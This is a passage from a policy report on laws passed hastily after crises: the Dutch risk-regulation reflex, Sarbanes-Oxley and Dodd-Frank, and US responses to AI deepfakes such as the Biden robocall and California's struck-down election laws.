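4. Members of parliament question the minister and demand a response.
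5. The minister feels forced to act and makes promises.
6. Civil servants enforce the existing policy more strictly or write a stricter one.

This chain can occur even when everyone means well and believes nothing false about the danger. It can also restart itself. *Nieuwe perspectieven bij het omgaan met risicos en verantwoordelijkheden* (2012) argues that a government that steps in quickly encourages people to see it as their main protection against risk. People then see the next accident as a government failure, and the government responds with more measures.

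The programme drew on some 200 interviews as well as meetings and conferences, according to *The Dutch Risk and Responsibility Programme* (2012). The Utrecht researchers looked more closely at politicians, approaching 34 current and former members of parliament and interviewing 21, from nine parties.

All 21 recognised the reflex. Nine called it a problem, but six, mostly on the left, did not, and some of those six pointed out that an incident can be a sign of something larger. Fifteen mentioned a public demand for safety that politicians want to meet. One member regretted having seized on an incident that turned out to be a suicide, but explained that a rival may speak first if you stop to check the facts.

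Some members also doubted that the chain often ends in a new rule. One saw parliament as a cushion that absorbs public emotion, so a heated debate can be enough. The interviews are good evidence that politicians feel pressure after an incident, but they cannot show how often that pressure produces a bad law. Trappenburg and her colleagues said that nobody had yet demonstrated the mechanism with thorough research.

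### Misread citizens and single-minded experts

Helsloot and Schmidt (2012), in *The Intractable Citizen and the Single-Minded Risk Expert*, argued that years of trying to cut excessive safety rules had achieved little, and that reformers had paid too little attention to two causes: officials misjudge how the public regards risk, and experts tend to concentrate on a single risk.

Van Tol had already said that the public will often accept more risk than politicians suppose, though the evidence he offered was a short video. The programme then commissioned a study in which three online groups of twenty citizens each spent a week discussing how government should handle risk. This is a reasonable way to find out what people think after reflection, but people with a week to consider trade-offs are in a very different position from a public that has just seen deaths on the news.

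A 2014 survey seems to point the other way. *Burgerbetrokkenheid bij veiligheidsbeleid*, a government document on involving citizens in safety policy, cites it under a title that translates as "Risks and the regulation reflex: even level-headed citizens expect rules". The same document notes that people can consider something dangerous and still accept it for its benefits. The two views may be compatible, since someone who accepts that accidents happen may still expect the government to regulate. Officials may well misread the public, but that doesn't mean the public would be content with no rule.

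Whether officials deal with the public directly or through journalists may matter as much as what the public believes. One member of parliament told the Utrecht researchers that local officials can persuade angry residents that an extra measure would not help. National politicians, the member said, deal instead with journalists, who are not persuaded by a good argument.

The evidence for the second cause is stronger. Like congressional committees, experts usually deal with one hazard at a time and do not compare it with others. Helsloot gave politicians an example at a meeting in November 2011. The government was buying out people living under high-voltage power lines because of a possible small increase in the risk of leukaemia. He put the cost at €1.7 billion and the benefit at perhaps one case prevented every two years. Even over fifty years, that comes to €68 million per case prevented.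 He suggested that free fruit would do more for public health.

The politicians explained why nobody proposes spending the money on fruit instead. Parliament debates whether to adopt a particular safety measure, and voting against it does not give a member the power to move the money to something better. Opposition members have the least chance of doing so. Trappenburg and her colleagues therefore recommended letting members make binding proposals to spend the money on a specific alternative, so that they would choose between two benefits rather than between safety and nothing.

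Such comparisons do not settle questions of values. The WRR dismissed the idea of measuring every danger on a single scale as an illusion. A family living under a power line, for example, may not have chosen the risk the way a smoker has.

### Does the reflex exist?

In 2011 the interior minister asked the WRR how the government could break the reflex. The council replied that nobody had shown that it existed. Most of the publications cited as evidence for it were about Britain and America, and the Dutch ones relied on anecdotes. Nobody had studied which rules resulted from even the country's worst disasters. Van Asselt and her colleagues called the reflex an untested hypothesis.

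They also had counterexamples. After a military Hercules aircraft crashed in 1996, killing 34 passengers, advisers recommended that such planes stop carrying passengers. Six years later the planes still carried passengers, and Dutch airports still had little knowledge of how to handle a crash. After a fire at a chemical plant in Moerdijk in 2011, parliament asked for a quick check of similar sites, which the WRR considered a useful reflex. Independent committees investigated a fireworks explosion in Enschede in 2000 and a café fire in Volendam in 2001. Neither asked for new rules, and both complained that officials had not enforced the existing ones.

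The WRR also pointed out that the Dutch rulebook had grown fairly steadily for thirty years, by about 2% a year, or about 80% in total. If disasters were the main cause, one would expect sudden jumps. This argument is weaker than it looks, because a few costly rules on legionella or power lines would hardly show in a count of all regulations, and the council conceded that incidents had had an enormous effect in some sectors.

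The council objected more strongly to the theory's account of the public. It knew of no survey that had directly asked Dutch people what they expected of government on physical safety. It warned that politicians might be acting on "expectations about expectations", and that believing in the reflex could change how they behave. Helsloot and Schmidt made a similar point about officials misreading citizens, but the council applied it to the reflex theory as well.

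The WRR seems right that a handful of notorious cases cannot establish a general tendency, but its own handful of counterexamples cannot rule one out. To settle the question, researchers would need to start from a list of incidents, rather than a list of bad rules, and track what happened after each one.

A 2011 thesis by Remco Roos, written for the programme, came closest to this. *De risicoregelreflex ontleed* (Pröpper, Smulders and Litjens, 2014) reports that Roos found that many incidents attract media coverage, but politicians take up only a small share of them and overreact to only some of those. An incident therefore rarely leads to a bad rule, although when it does, the rule can be very expensive.

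Pröpper and his co-authors, consultants working for the ministry, then compared 23 cases in detail. They counted a measure as an overreaction only if officials had weighed it poorly and it had turned out badly. This test is narrower than asking whether a policy cost more than the risk justified, because it excludes policies that turned out badly after careful consideration.

| Result | Cases | Examples |
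|---|---|---|
| Carefully weighed, no overreaction | 16 | A fatal wind turbine fire; a proposal for compulsory cycle helmets |
| Hasty, but turned out well | 1 | Inspections of fumigated shipping containers |
| Hasty, and turned out badly | 6 | Legionella; power lines; asbestos in schools; railway signals |

The 23 cases came from a collection that other researchers assembled to study the reflex. They are not a random sample, so the share of overreactions, about a quarter, is weak evidence about incidents in general. But even in a collection assembled for this purpose, most of the decisions passed.

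To find what set the six overreactions apart, the consultants scored each case on 43 factors that might encourage or restrain an overreaction. Neither the size of the risk nor the amount of media coverage made much difference. All six had a strong lobby for government action, a known technique for reducing the risk, and a group of victims who seemed unable to cope with it alone. Ministers or local officials in these cases were also more likely to have promised measures too early, and then could not back down without losing face.

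These results are suggestive at best. Only nine of the 43 factors passed the usual test of statistical significance, and about two would be expected to pass by chance alone. Some are also close to circular. For example, time pressure naturally goes with overreaction if the definition of overreaction includes hasty decisions. The consultants noted that cases with no media coverage would never have entered the collection, so coverage may still affect which incidents reach politicians. Early promises and lobbying seem to matter more after that point.

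### Attempts to slow ministers down

Britain tried to deal with the problem before the Netherlands did. Its Better Regulation Commission published a report on risk and regulation in 2006, and a new Risk and Regulation Advisory Council took over the subject in 2008. The government had set up the council as a temporary body, and it closed after publishing its final report in 2009, with no permanent successor.

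Its clearest achievement was its influence abroad. The Dutch programme built on its work, and van Tol said his account of the reflex drew heavily on two Britons, Donald Macrae and Simon Webb. One idea he passed on was that if people think every accident is preventable, then every accident is somebody's fault. Everyone involved therefore tries to protect themselves from blame, and the safety system becomes top-heavy.

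Van Tol therefore argued that Dutch ministers should admit that accidents happen and should not promise that one will never happen again. He thought accident inquiries should stick to the facts, because their recommendations tend to assume that every accident was avoidable. He also thought that people exposed to a risk should get some of the benefit. In his view, residents might have accepted a plan to store carbon dioxide under their homes if they had received a guarantee of the homes' value.

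Others wanted to build delay into the procedure. The research institute of the Christian Democrats, then a governing party, proposed a six-month cooling-off period after an incident. Eight of the 21 politicians in the Utrecht study called for more calm, reflection and research. According to the Dutch Ministry of Infrastructure and the Environment's *Explicitly dealing with safety* (2014), a speaker at a conference that year recommended a parliamentary committee on risk. *How to escape the vicious circle* (2012) compared three other remedies: more individual responsibility, strict cost-benefit calculation and more citizen participation. It found serious disadvantages in each and concluded that taking time after a critical event might be best.

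The Dutch programme made the reflex a familiar idea among officials, but it is hard to show that the programme changed decisions. Two cases from 2013, when the programme was well under way, suggest opposite conclusions. In October a fire in a wind turbine killed two mechanics. Experts told the press that known precautions could have prevented it, and members of parliament asked why there were no emergency plans. The ministers said they would wait for the investigations before discussing new measures.

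In December the government agreed to fit a safety system to about 2,800 more railway signals, at a cost of about €112 million. Two years earlier a minister had said she had no plans to do this, but since then two trains had collided in Amsterdam, killing one passenger. Pröpper and colleagues found that the letter to parliament gave no estimate of the benefits and did not explain why the government had changed its mind. The crash may have been a good reason to reconsider the decision, but one death does not by itself show that the earlier judgement was wrong.

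Van Tol's programme was sometimes too quick to dismiss what can be learned from an incident. He called it irrational to believe that a recent accident makes another more likely, and said the opposite was nearer the truth. That may be true if people become more careful, but an accident can also reveal a danger that few had taken seriously, as the Bovenkarspel outbreak did with whirlpool spas.

Delay also does harm, as the case of the one hasty measure that turned out well shows. From 1999, journalists and members of parliament drew attention to pesticide gas in shipping containers, which made some of the workers who unloaded them ill. For years the minister maintained that this was the transport companies' responsibility. After another incident in 2008, parliament demanded inspections of 1,000 containers a year, although nobody knew how large the risk was or what the inspections would cost.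 The inspections turned out to be fairly cheap and pushed the companies to take precautions themselves, so after a few years the government could hand the responsibility back to them.

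## Financial laws after Enron and the 2008 crash

Congress passed two very large laws within eight years, both after financial disasters. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 dealt with accounting fraud, and the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 dealt mainly with the danger that one failing bank will bring down others. American scholars disagree about whether Congress should wait before passing such laws, as the Dutch officials wanted ministers to do before making rules. Roberta Romano, a law professor at Yale, thinks a crisis is a bad time to write them. John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia, accepts that they are rushed but thinks Congress will not pass them at any other time.

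### Enron, WorldCom and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

Enron, an energy trading company, went bankrupt in December 2001 after investors learned that it had hidden large debts in partnerships outside its main accounts. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved those accounts while earning consulting fees from Enron. At the time, American auditors largely regulated themselves.

According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act Working?*, accounting and business lobbies strongly opposed a reform bill at first. In late June 2002, the telephone company WorldCom admitted that it had inflated its profits by recording $3.8 billion of ordinary running costs as investments. President Bush signed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act five weeks later, on 30 July. The Senate had passed it 99 to 0, according to Compliance Week, and only three members of the House voted against it. The frauds were real and very large,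 but nobody knew whether the bill's remedies would have prevented them.

*SOX after Ten Years* (Coates and Srinivasan, 2014) describes two core parts of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. The first created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which sets standards for auditors, inspects their work and disciplines them. The second, section 404, covers internal controls, the procedures a company uses to prevent theft and false entries, such as requiring a second person to approve a large payment. Managers must report each year on whether these controls work, and an outside auditor must check the managers' report.

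Section 404 was less intrusive than its reputation suggests. A 1977 law already required listed companies to have adequate controls. Section 404 required them to disclose serious weaknesses in those controls, but not to change any, and relied on investors to react. A company's share price fell by about 1% on average when it disclosed a serious weakness. Of 733 companies that disclosed a serious weakness in the three years to 2006, 59% had fixed it within a year, while 30% were still reporting the same weakness after three years.

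### What the internal-control audit cost and achieved

The roughly 1,000 largest American companies spent an average of $5.9 million each on section 404 in its first year. Costs fell by 15 to 40% in the second year as companies and auditors gained experience, and by roughly another quarter after 2007, when the oversight board let auditors concentrate on the main risks instead of testing everything in detail. By 2012 companies worth less than $10 billion were paying their auditors about $350,000 a year for the section 404 audit.

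Small companies bore the heaviest burden for their size. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, had postponed section 404 for companies worth less than $75 million. The economist Peter Iliev compared companies just above and just below that line and found that section 404 raised audit fees by 86%. For an average company worth $135 million, the increase was about $528,000 in one year, or 0.4% of the company's value.

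The evidence is weak that the Act deterred companies from going public or made managers timid, as critics also predicted. The number of small companies going public had already dropped in 2001, before the Act, and did not recover after Congress exempted small companies from the audit. Investment fell among companies just above the $75 million line, but it fell similarly among the exempt companies just below it. However, 370 small companies withdrew their shares from public registration in 2002–2004, compared with 114 in 1998–2001. The companies that withdrew tended to have poor accounts and weak boards, so it is unclear whether the public lost anything when they left.

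Iliev's comparison also found that companies that had to comply reported their profits more cautiously, which is some of the best evidence of a benefit. The share of audited companies whose controls failed the check fell from 16.9% in 2005 to 2.4% in 2010. Auditors detected 24% of known corporate frauds after the Act, compared with 6% before. But the system missed most of the cases it was meant to catch, since only a third of the companies that later had to make major corrections to their accounts had reported a weakness beforehand.

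In a government survey published in 2013, 80% of companies said the auditor's check had improved their controls. But in an earlier SEC survey, only 19% thought the benefits of section 404 exceeded the costs, even after the 2007 changes, and another 20% thought the two were about equal.

After reviewing more than 120 studies, Coates and Srinivasan could not say whether the Act had done more good than harm. Congress had applied it to nearly every large listed company, so researchers had no similar group for comparison. The $75 million line was one of the few places where they could isolate the effect of section 404, and officials had drawn it as a concession to small companies, not as an experiment. The Act's costs are also much easier to count than the frauds it prevented, which helps its opponents politically whether or not the Act did more good than harm.

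### Exemptions for smaller companies

The near-unanimous support for the Act did not last. Romano (2025) recounts in *Does the Sarbanes-Oxley Act Have a Future?* that within a few years the Act's supporters had to fend off attempts to rewrite it. The 2008 financial crisis then drew Congress's attention elsewhere, but in 2010 Congress still made the exemption for companies below $75 million permanent as part of Dodd-Frank. In 2012 it gave most newly listed companies up to five years before they needed the auditor's check.

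In May 2026 the SEC proposed a much larger exemption to encourage more companies to go public. Umesh (2026), in *SEC audit rule rollback puts $400m in accounting fees at risk*, reports that it would cover companies with less than $2 billion of publicly traded shares, and every newly listed company for five years, even one worth more than $1 trillion. About 1,700 more companies would be exempt from the check. The law professor George Georgiev (2026) objected in a letter to the SEC that lighter rules would become the default for about 81% of the American companies in the SEC's analysis. He argued that Congress had meant the exemption for new companies to be temporary, and that the proposal would make it permanent for most of them. Maynard Nexsen's *SEC Proposes to Fundamentally Reshape the Rules Governing Public Company Reporting* notes that the changes could apply from 2027 if the SEC adopts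 them before the end of 2026.

Accounting firms, whose lobby fought the original bill, are now defending the audit requirement. Umesh estimates that they could lose more than $400 million in fees, or roughly $235,000 for each company that would become exempt. Their support helps explain why the requirement has lasted, but it is not good evidence that the audits are worth the money.

The oversight board has held up better. It collects fees from companies and audit firms, so it does not depend on Congress for its yearly budget, and in 2010 it survived a Supreme Court challenge with only one provision struck down. It was still setting standards in November 2026, when the SEC approved changes to its rules on quality control at audit firms (Bramwell 2026, *SEC Approval of QC 1000 Amendments a 'Significant Milestone for the PCAOB'*). But the board had moved toward loosening its requirements. In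 June it had proposed dropping some of the standards it adopted in 2024, including one that required the largest firms to bring in an outside expert, according to Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*.

### Dodd-Frank and the $50 billion line

The 2008 crash began with risky American mortgages, which banks had packaged and sold to investors around the world. The investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in September, and the government rescued the insurer AIG for fear that other firms would follow. Congress passed Dodd-Frank almost two years later, in July 2010. It moved more slowly than it had on Sarbanes-Oxley, but it still passed the law six months before its own commission on the causes of the crash published its report.

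The law placed every bank with more than $50 billion in assets under stricter supervision. These banks had to hold more capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses before depositors are at risk. They also had to undergo stress tests, which estimate whether a bank would survive a severe recession.

In the Dodd-Frank Act, Congress left much of the detail to government agencies and required them to write about 400 rules. *Further Assessment of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation* (Romano, 2014) reports that after four years all 280 of the law's deadlines had passed and the agencies had missed 45% of them. They had yet to propose nearly a quarter of the rules. Intense lobbying was one cause of the delay.

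The rules on bankers' pay never took effect. Coffee (2018), in *The retreat from systemic risk regulation*, notes that Citigroup lost $27.7 billion in the crisis and still paid $5.33 billion in bonuses. If bankers get a bonus when a deal closes, they have a reason to close it even if they expect it to go bad later. Congress told regulators to restrain pay that encouraged excessive risk. Draft rules would have delayed up to 60% of some bonuses for as long as four years, so that a bank could take the money back if losses appeared. Banks objected, partly because their traders might leave for hedge funds, which the rules did not cover. Regulators adopted neither their 2011 draft nor their 2016 revision, and the Trump administration shelved the effort.

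In 2018 Congress, with votes from both parties, raised the threshold for stricter bank supervision from $50 billion in assets to $250 billion. According to Coffee, almost everyone agreed by then that $50 billion had been too low. He worried that $250 billion might be too high, because Countrywide, the largest lender of risky mortgages before the crash, had been between the two thresholds. The law still let the Federal Reserve apply the stricter standards to particular banks above $100 billion.

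### The failure of Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology companies in California, had about $209 billion in assets at the end of 2022, roughly triple its total three years earlier. Its chief executive, Greg Becker, had urged the Senate in 2015 to raise the $50 billion threshold above which banks faced stricter federal rules. The bank had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds while interest rates were low, and the bonds lost value when rates rose in 2022. On 8 March 2023 it announced a $1.8 billion loss from selling some of them. Customers withdrew $42 billion the next day and asked to withdraw another $100 billion on 10 March, when regulators closed the bank. The government guaranteed all its deposits, even those above the federal insurance limit, to stop the panic from spreading.

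The Federal Reserve's own review of Silicon Valley Bank's failure, which its vice chair Michael Barr published in April 2023, first blamed the bank's directors and managers for neglecting the risk from rising interest rates. It then blamed the Federal Reserve's supervisors, who had been slow to see how vulnerable the bank was and had not forced it to fix the problems they found. When the bank failed, it had 31 unresolved warnings from supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks. The review also blamed the way the Federal Reserve had carried out the 2018 law. The Federal Reserve's 2019 rules had weakened or delayed the requirements for banks of this size, and a change in attitude had made supervisors less assertive.

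Defenders of the 2018 law deny that it caused Silicon Valley Bank's failure. They include Barney Frank, one of the two legislators Dodd-Frank is named after, who was a director of Signature Bank when it failed the same weekend. The law let the Federal Reserve keep stricter rules for banks above $100 billion, so the decision to relax them was largely the Fed's. The usual stress tests might not have helped, because their scenarios were mostly recessions in which interest rates fall. Supervisors had also found many of Silicon Valley Bank's problems without extra rules. Neither Frank nor Barr is neutral, since Signature had benefited from the higher threshold and Barr had helped design Dodd-Frank as a Treasury official.

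The review also considered an older rule on how much cash and easily sold assets a bank must hold. It estimated that Silicon Valley Bank would have been about 9% short of that requirement in December 2022, three months before the run. A clear breach would have given supervisors stronger grounds to act, though they had been slow to use the grounds they already had. The 2018 law and the rules that followed probably removed a safeguard that might have worked, but that does not show they caused the failure.

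By 2026 Congress had not brought the asset threshold back down, but in July 2023 regulators proposed stricter capital rules for all banks with more than $100 billion in assets. Banks campaigned against the plan, and in September 2024 the Federal Reserve's Michael Barr said he would drop most of it for banks with less than $250 billion.

### Should laws written in a crisis expire?

Romano argues in *Regulating in the Dark and a Postscript Assessment of the Iron Law* that Sarbanes-Oxley and Dodd-Frank went wrong in the same way. Congress acted before anyone understood what had happened. It needed a bill quickly, so it used ready-made proposals that campaigners had designed for other problems. For example, it copied Sarbanes-Oxley's Section 404 from a 1991 banking law without asking whether it would suit listed companies of every size. Financial firms also change their behaviour in response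 to new rules, which makes the effects hard to predict. Even once a law's flaws are obvious, it is hard to repeal because both houses and the president normally have to agree.

Her solution is to give every crisis law a sunset clause of five or six years. She thinks an expiry date alone would lead to a careless review, so she also wants the law to set criteria for judging its success, fund a panel of independent experts and guarantee a vote on the panel's advice. Lawmakers could write the same provisions into an AI law. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Crisis-driven Financial Regulation* describes a second part of her plan, in which agencies would use waivers to let some firms operate under different rules for a trial period. Reviewers could then compare firms under different rules, as the $75 million line allowed by accident.

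Romano cites the American states as evidence that sunsets work. In the late 1970s, 35 of them passed laws requiring regular reviews of their agencies. The reviews closed some minor agencies and improved others, but enthusiasm had faded by 1990 because the reviews took so much time and money. This evidence is limited and mostly qualitative, and it concerns ordinary agencies rather than laws that a powerful industry wants repealed.

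Coffee (2012), in *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank*, starts from the same history and draws the opposite lesson. Coffee argues that a few rich banks lobby all the time, while the many scattered investors seldom organise. A crisis briefly reverses this, because public anger makes it worthwhile for politicians to organise people who are usually passive. When the anger fades, the industry regains its influence and the law weakens, first through compromises in the detailed rules, then mild enforcement and finally amendment. Coffee calls this cycle the "Regulatory Sine Curve". Unlike the fading of a cascade, it can happen without anyone changing their mind about the danger.

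If Coffee is right, a sunset clause gives the industry a fixed date on which it can defeat the law, several years after the public has stopped paying attention. Opponents could end the law by blocking its renewal, without needing the votes to repeal it. He also argues that agencies usually correct the worst mistakes in crisis laws even when those laws have no expiry date.

Romano replies that industry also faces organised opponents. Unions, public pension funds and trial lawyers lobby on financial rules even in quiet years, and businesses often disagree with one another, as large and small companies did over Sarbanes-Oxley. She thinks an industry would find it harder to control a public review in Congress than the technical work of an agency. She also calls Coffee inconsistent for saying both that industry dominates the agencies and that the agencies can be trusted to fix bad rules.

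The two laws suggest that industry pressure can lead regulators either to fix a rule or to abandon it. Companies complained about the cost of section 404, research supported them, and the oversight board made the audit cheaper but kept it. The agencies gave up on the pay rules after banks complained about them. Romano and Coffee also disagree about how quickly the board corrected the audit standard. It relaxed the standard three years after issuing it, which Coffee considers quick. Romano answers that the board acted under pressure from Congress, and that small companies waited eight years for a permanent exemption.

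One way to test the sunset proposal is to imagine that each law had expired after five years. Sarbanes-Oxley would have come up for renewal in July 2007, when complaints about section 404 were common and the crash was still a year away. Congress would probably have renewed it with a lighter audit requirement, which is close to what happened anyway. Dodd-Frank would have come up in July 2015, when Republicans controlled both houses. They had voted against the law almost unanimously, so they would have been unlikely to renew it in full.

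Real sunset clauses have had mixed results. Congress let the Superfund taxes lapse when the cleanups were far from finished, but it has kept renewing the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, a financial regulator it created in 1974 with an expiry date.

Another of Romano's examples weakens her case against haste. Expert bank regulators from the leading economies negotiated Basel II, an agreement on bank capital, from 1998 to 2004, with no crisis rushing them. She argues that the agreement still encouraged banks to hold the mortgage investments that collapsed in 2008. If so, rules written slowly need a later review as much as hasty ones do. Decisions to deregulate need one too. The 2018 law had no expiry date either, and Congress did not have to vote on it again after Silicon Valley Bank failed.

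Coffee's theory explains Dodd-Frank better than Sarbanes-Oxley, whose main parts have lasted more than twenty years. In his 2018 essay, he suggests that financial laws last longer when the crisis has obvious villains and the law targets them. Few politicians want to defend fraud, but most people like easy credit, and hardly anyone outside banking has a strong opinion about where to set a size threshold for banks. He adds that Europe was slower than America both to pass reforms after 2008 and to retreat from them, possibly because no single party can control the European Union.

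Coffee proposes a permanent watchdog outside the government, funded by a levy on the industry. Its members would choose their successors, comment publicly on any change to the rules and perhaps delay a change for up to a year. The watchdog is much like Romano's expert panel. The main difference is that if Congress does nothing, the law expires under her plan and stays in force under his. Congress could also require Romano's review and a vote but keep the law in place if the vote failed. That would reduce both the pressure to fix a bad law and the risk of losing a good one.

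### Which provisions lasted

| Provision | What happened to it | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight board for auditors (2002) | Still operating, though it has begun to loosen some standards | It has its own income and began work soon after the law passed |
| Auditor's check on internal controls (2002) | Still required of larger companies; the SEC proposed a much wider exemption in 2026 | Auditors earn fees from it, but small companies found it expensive |
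| Stricter supervision above $50 billion (2010) | Congress raised the line to $250 billion in 2018 | Most experts thought the line too low, and banks lobbied to raise it |
| Limits on bankers' pay (2010) | Never took effect | Six agencies had to agree on the rules, and banks opposed them |

*The Contingent Origins of Financial Legislation* (2021) contrasts Romano's view with Charles Calomiris and Stephen Haber's theory that lasting coalitions of interest groups produce financial laws. Such coalitions may also help laws survive. The audit requirement created a group that profits from it and will defend it every year, even if the public forgets Enron. The pay rules had no such group. They would have protected taxpayers and depositors, few of whom knew the rules were missing.

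Congress set up the oversight board in the Act itself, so anyone who wanted to abolish it afterward had to win a court case or pass a new law. But Congress left the pay rules for agencies to write later, so the banks could block the rules by keeping the agencies from finishing them.

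## Fast AI laws after election deepfakes and chatbot-linked suicides

One early AI scare came in January 2024, when thousands of voters received a phone call in a fake version of President Biden's voice. A federal agency ruled 18 days later that an old telephone law covered such calls, whereas American regulators had spent years writing the detailed rules under Dodd-Frank. State legislatures passed new laws against election deepfakes, which are convincing fake images or recordings of real people. Other laws followed lawsuits by parents whose teenage children had died by suicide after long use of chatbots.

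### The Biden robocall

The calls went out on the evening of 21 January, two days before New Hampshire's Democratic presidential primary, and used a cloned voice to tell people to save their vote for the November election. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telephone networks, traced them to Steve Kramer, a political consultant. According to the FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024), Kramer wrote the script and paid a street magician $150 to make the recording with commercial voice-cloning software. A contractor then placed 9,581 calls, which appeared to come from a former state party chair who was helping to run Biden's primary campaign.

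Kramer had worked for Dean Phillips, one of Biden's rivals, whose campaign denied any involvement. Kramer said he had wanted to warn people about AI, and that the rules would never have changed without him. If so, he was an availability entrepreneur who staged his own focusing event. But he gave this explanation after he was caught, when he had a reason to justify himself.

The FCC responded on 8 February with *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (2024). The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 restricts calls that use an "artificial or prerecorded voice" without the recipient's consent. The FCC ruled that a cloned voice is artificial because no person is speaking. Callers who use one therefore need consent and must identify themselves, and state attorneys general can sue violators.

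The FCC's ruling was less hasty than it looks. The agency had opened an inquiry into AI calls in November 2023 and had already suggested that the 1991 law covered voice cloning. Twenty-six state attorneys general urged it to confirm this on 16 January, five days before Kramer's calls. Nobody who commented on the question opposed the ruling. The calls probably affected the ruling's timing more than its content.

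### The penalties and the trial

The FCC based Kramer's fine on the Truth in Caller ID Act of 2009, not on the ruling. The Act bans displaying a false number to defraud or cause harm, so the FCC could have imposed the same fine if Kramer had hired a human impressionist. It started from its usual $1,000 a call, doubled that because the deception was deliberate and harmful, and multiplied the result by a sample of 3,000 calls it had checked, which came to $6 million.

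Kramer has refused to pay his fine, and the FCC cannot make him. The Supreme Court held in June 2026 that the FCC's fines do not bind anyone until the Justice Department wins a jury trial, as the Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) explains. The department has five years from the date of a fine to sue, so it has until September 2029 to sue Kramer.

New Hampshire prosecutors charged Kramer with 11 felony counts of voter suppression and 11 counts of impersonating a candidate. He admitted arranging the calls, but a jury acquitted him on all 22 counts in June 2025, as NHPR's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025) reports. He argued that the national party had refused to recognise the primary, so it was a meaningless straw poll that the voter suppression law did not cover.

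Five months later a federal judge ordered Kramer to pay $7,500 to each of three voters who had sued, and banned him from repeating the conduct anywhere in the country. Kramer had not appeared in court. AP's *Political consultant defies court order in lawsuit over AI robocalls* reports that he said he would not pay that either.

The FCC had more success with Lingo Telecom, the company that carried the calls. WBUR (2024) reported that the FCC first sought $2 million and settled for $1 million. Lingo also agreed to adopt policies to stop such calls. A telephone company has to deal with the FCC as long as it stays in business, so it has much more reason to settle than a consultant does.

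The FCC's ruling has fairly firm legal support. A federal appeals court had already described AI-generated speech as an artificial voice in 2023. But the Supreme Court decided in June 2025 that trial courts need not follow the agency's reading of the 1991 law. Enforcement has been uneven, and there is no good evidence on whether the ruling reduced fake calls. The FCC can revise the ruling by a simple vote, so it can easily correct mistakes, but a new administration can just as easily change course. In 2024 the agency proposed that callers disclose AI voices at the start of a call. AP reported that the agency was still developing AI rules when Donald Trump won the presidency, and that it has since shown signs of loosening regulation.

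### California's two election laws

States went further than the FCC by regulating what deepfakes depict. By early 2026, more than half had laws that banned deceptive AI-generated campaign media or required a disclaimer on it, according to *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026). California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two of the strictest on 17 September 2024, seven weeks before the presidential election. That July he had objected to a parody advertisement by Christopher Kohls, who posts political satire online as Mr Reagan. In it, a cloned voice of Kamala Harris, then the Democratic candidate, mocked her own campaign.

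The first law, AB 2655, applied to large social media platforms. Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025) reports that platforms would have had to remove deepfakes of candidates that users reported close to an election. The law would also have required labels on some other posts. Ballotpedia's *AI deepfake policy in California* says that candidates, officials and public prosecutors could ask a court to order a platform to comply. The law would not have affected the New Hampshire calls because they went out by telephone.

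The second, AB 2839, applied to the people who spread deepfakes. In the 120 days before an election, it banned realistic fake recordings or images likely to damage a candidate's reputation or chances. It also covered fakes of election officials, ballots and voting machines likely to undermine confidence in the result. Anyone who received such material could sue for damages. Satirists could publish it only with a label saying it was manipulated.

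The Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute sued on Kohls's behalf minutes after Newsom signed AB 2839, according to the institute's *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024). The satirical site The Babylon Bee, the video platform Rumble and Elon Musk's company X also sued. Judge John Mendez heard the cases together and blocked most of the law on 2 October 2024, 15 days after the signing.

### Why the court struck them down

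AB 2655 failed because of section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, a federal law that shields online platforms from liability for most of what their users post. Federal law prevails over state laws on the same subject, a principle called preemption. According to the Daily Journal's *Federal judge strikes down California deepfake law* (2025), Mendez ruled from the bench in August 2025 that section 230 preempted the entire statute. He did not decide whether AB 2655 also violated free speech.

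AB 2839 raised no such problem for individual speakers, and Mendez struck it down later that month under the First Amendment. In *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), decided in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, he reasoned that the law applied only to speech on particular subjects, such as candidates and ballots. He found that it also favoured one viewpoint, since it banned a fake that made a candidate look corrupt but allowed one that made the same candidate look heroic. And it treated speakers differently, because candidates and broadcasters could publish some deceptive material with a disclaimer while others could not.

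Any law with these features faces strict scrutiny, the most demanding test in American constitutional law. The state must show that the law serves a compelling interest and restricts speech no more than necessary. Mendez agreed that protecting elections from deepfakes was a compelling interest, but he thought California could protect them in ways that restricted less speech. He also found the law too vague for people to know what it prohibited.

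California had compared AB 2839 to long-standing rules on defamation and fraud, which courts allow. Mendez replied that fraud requires someone to have relied on the lie or suffered an injury, while AB 2839 required neither. The law also went beyond defamation by punishing material that was only likely to do harm, including to a candidate's electoral prospects.

The telephone law avoids most of these objections. It requires consent for an artificial voice regardless of what the voice says, so no official has to decide whether a political message is false or satirical. But it only works for calls, and a similar consent rule would make little sense for videos that people choose to watch.

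After the two defeats, California's legislature could still write a narrower version of AB 2839. The Supreme Court suggested in 2018 that states may prohibit messages intended to mislead voters about voting requirements and procedures. That would cover a false claim that people who vote in a primary cannot vote in November. If the AB 2655 ruling stands, however, redrafting that law will not let the state make platforms remove users' posts. Congress can require removal because it wrote section 230, and it did so for sexual deepfakes in the 2025 Take It Down Act.

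### Appeals and similar cases

California appealed the AB 2655 ruling. Cahill (2026), the law firm representing X, filed its answer in March 2026 with the federal appeals court for the western states, arguing that two separate parts of section 230 preempt the law.

Other states' laws have run into similar problems in court. Curl and Rozenshtein note that a federal court blocked Hawaii's law in January 2026, and that the Hawaii and California courts both worried that broad bans would discourage parody and satire.

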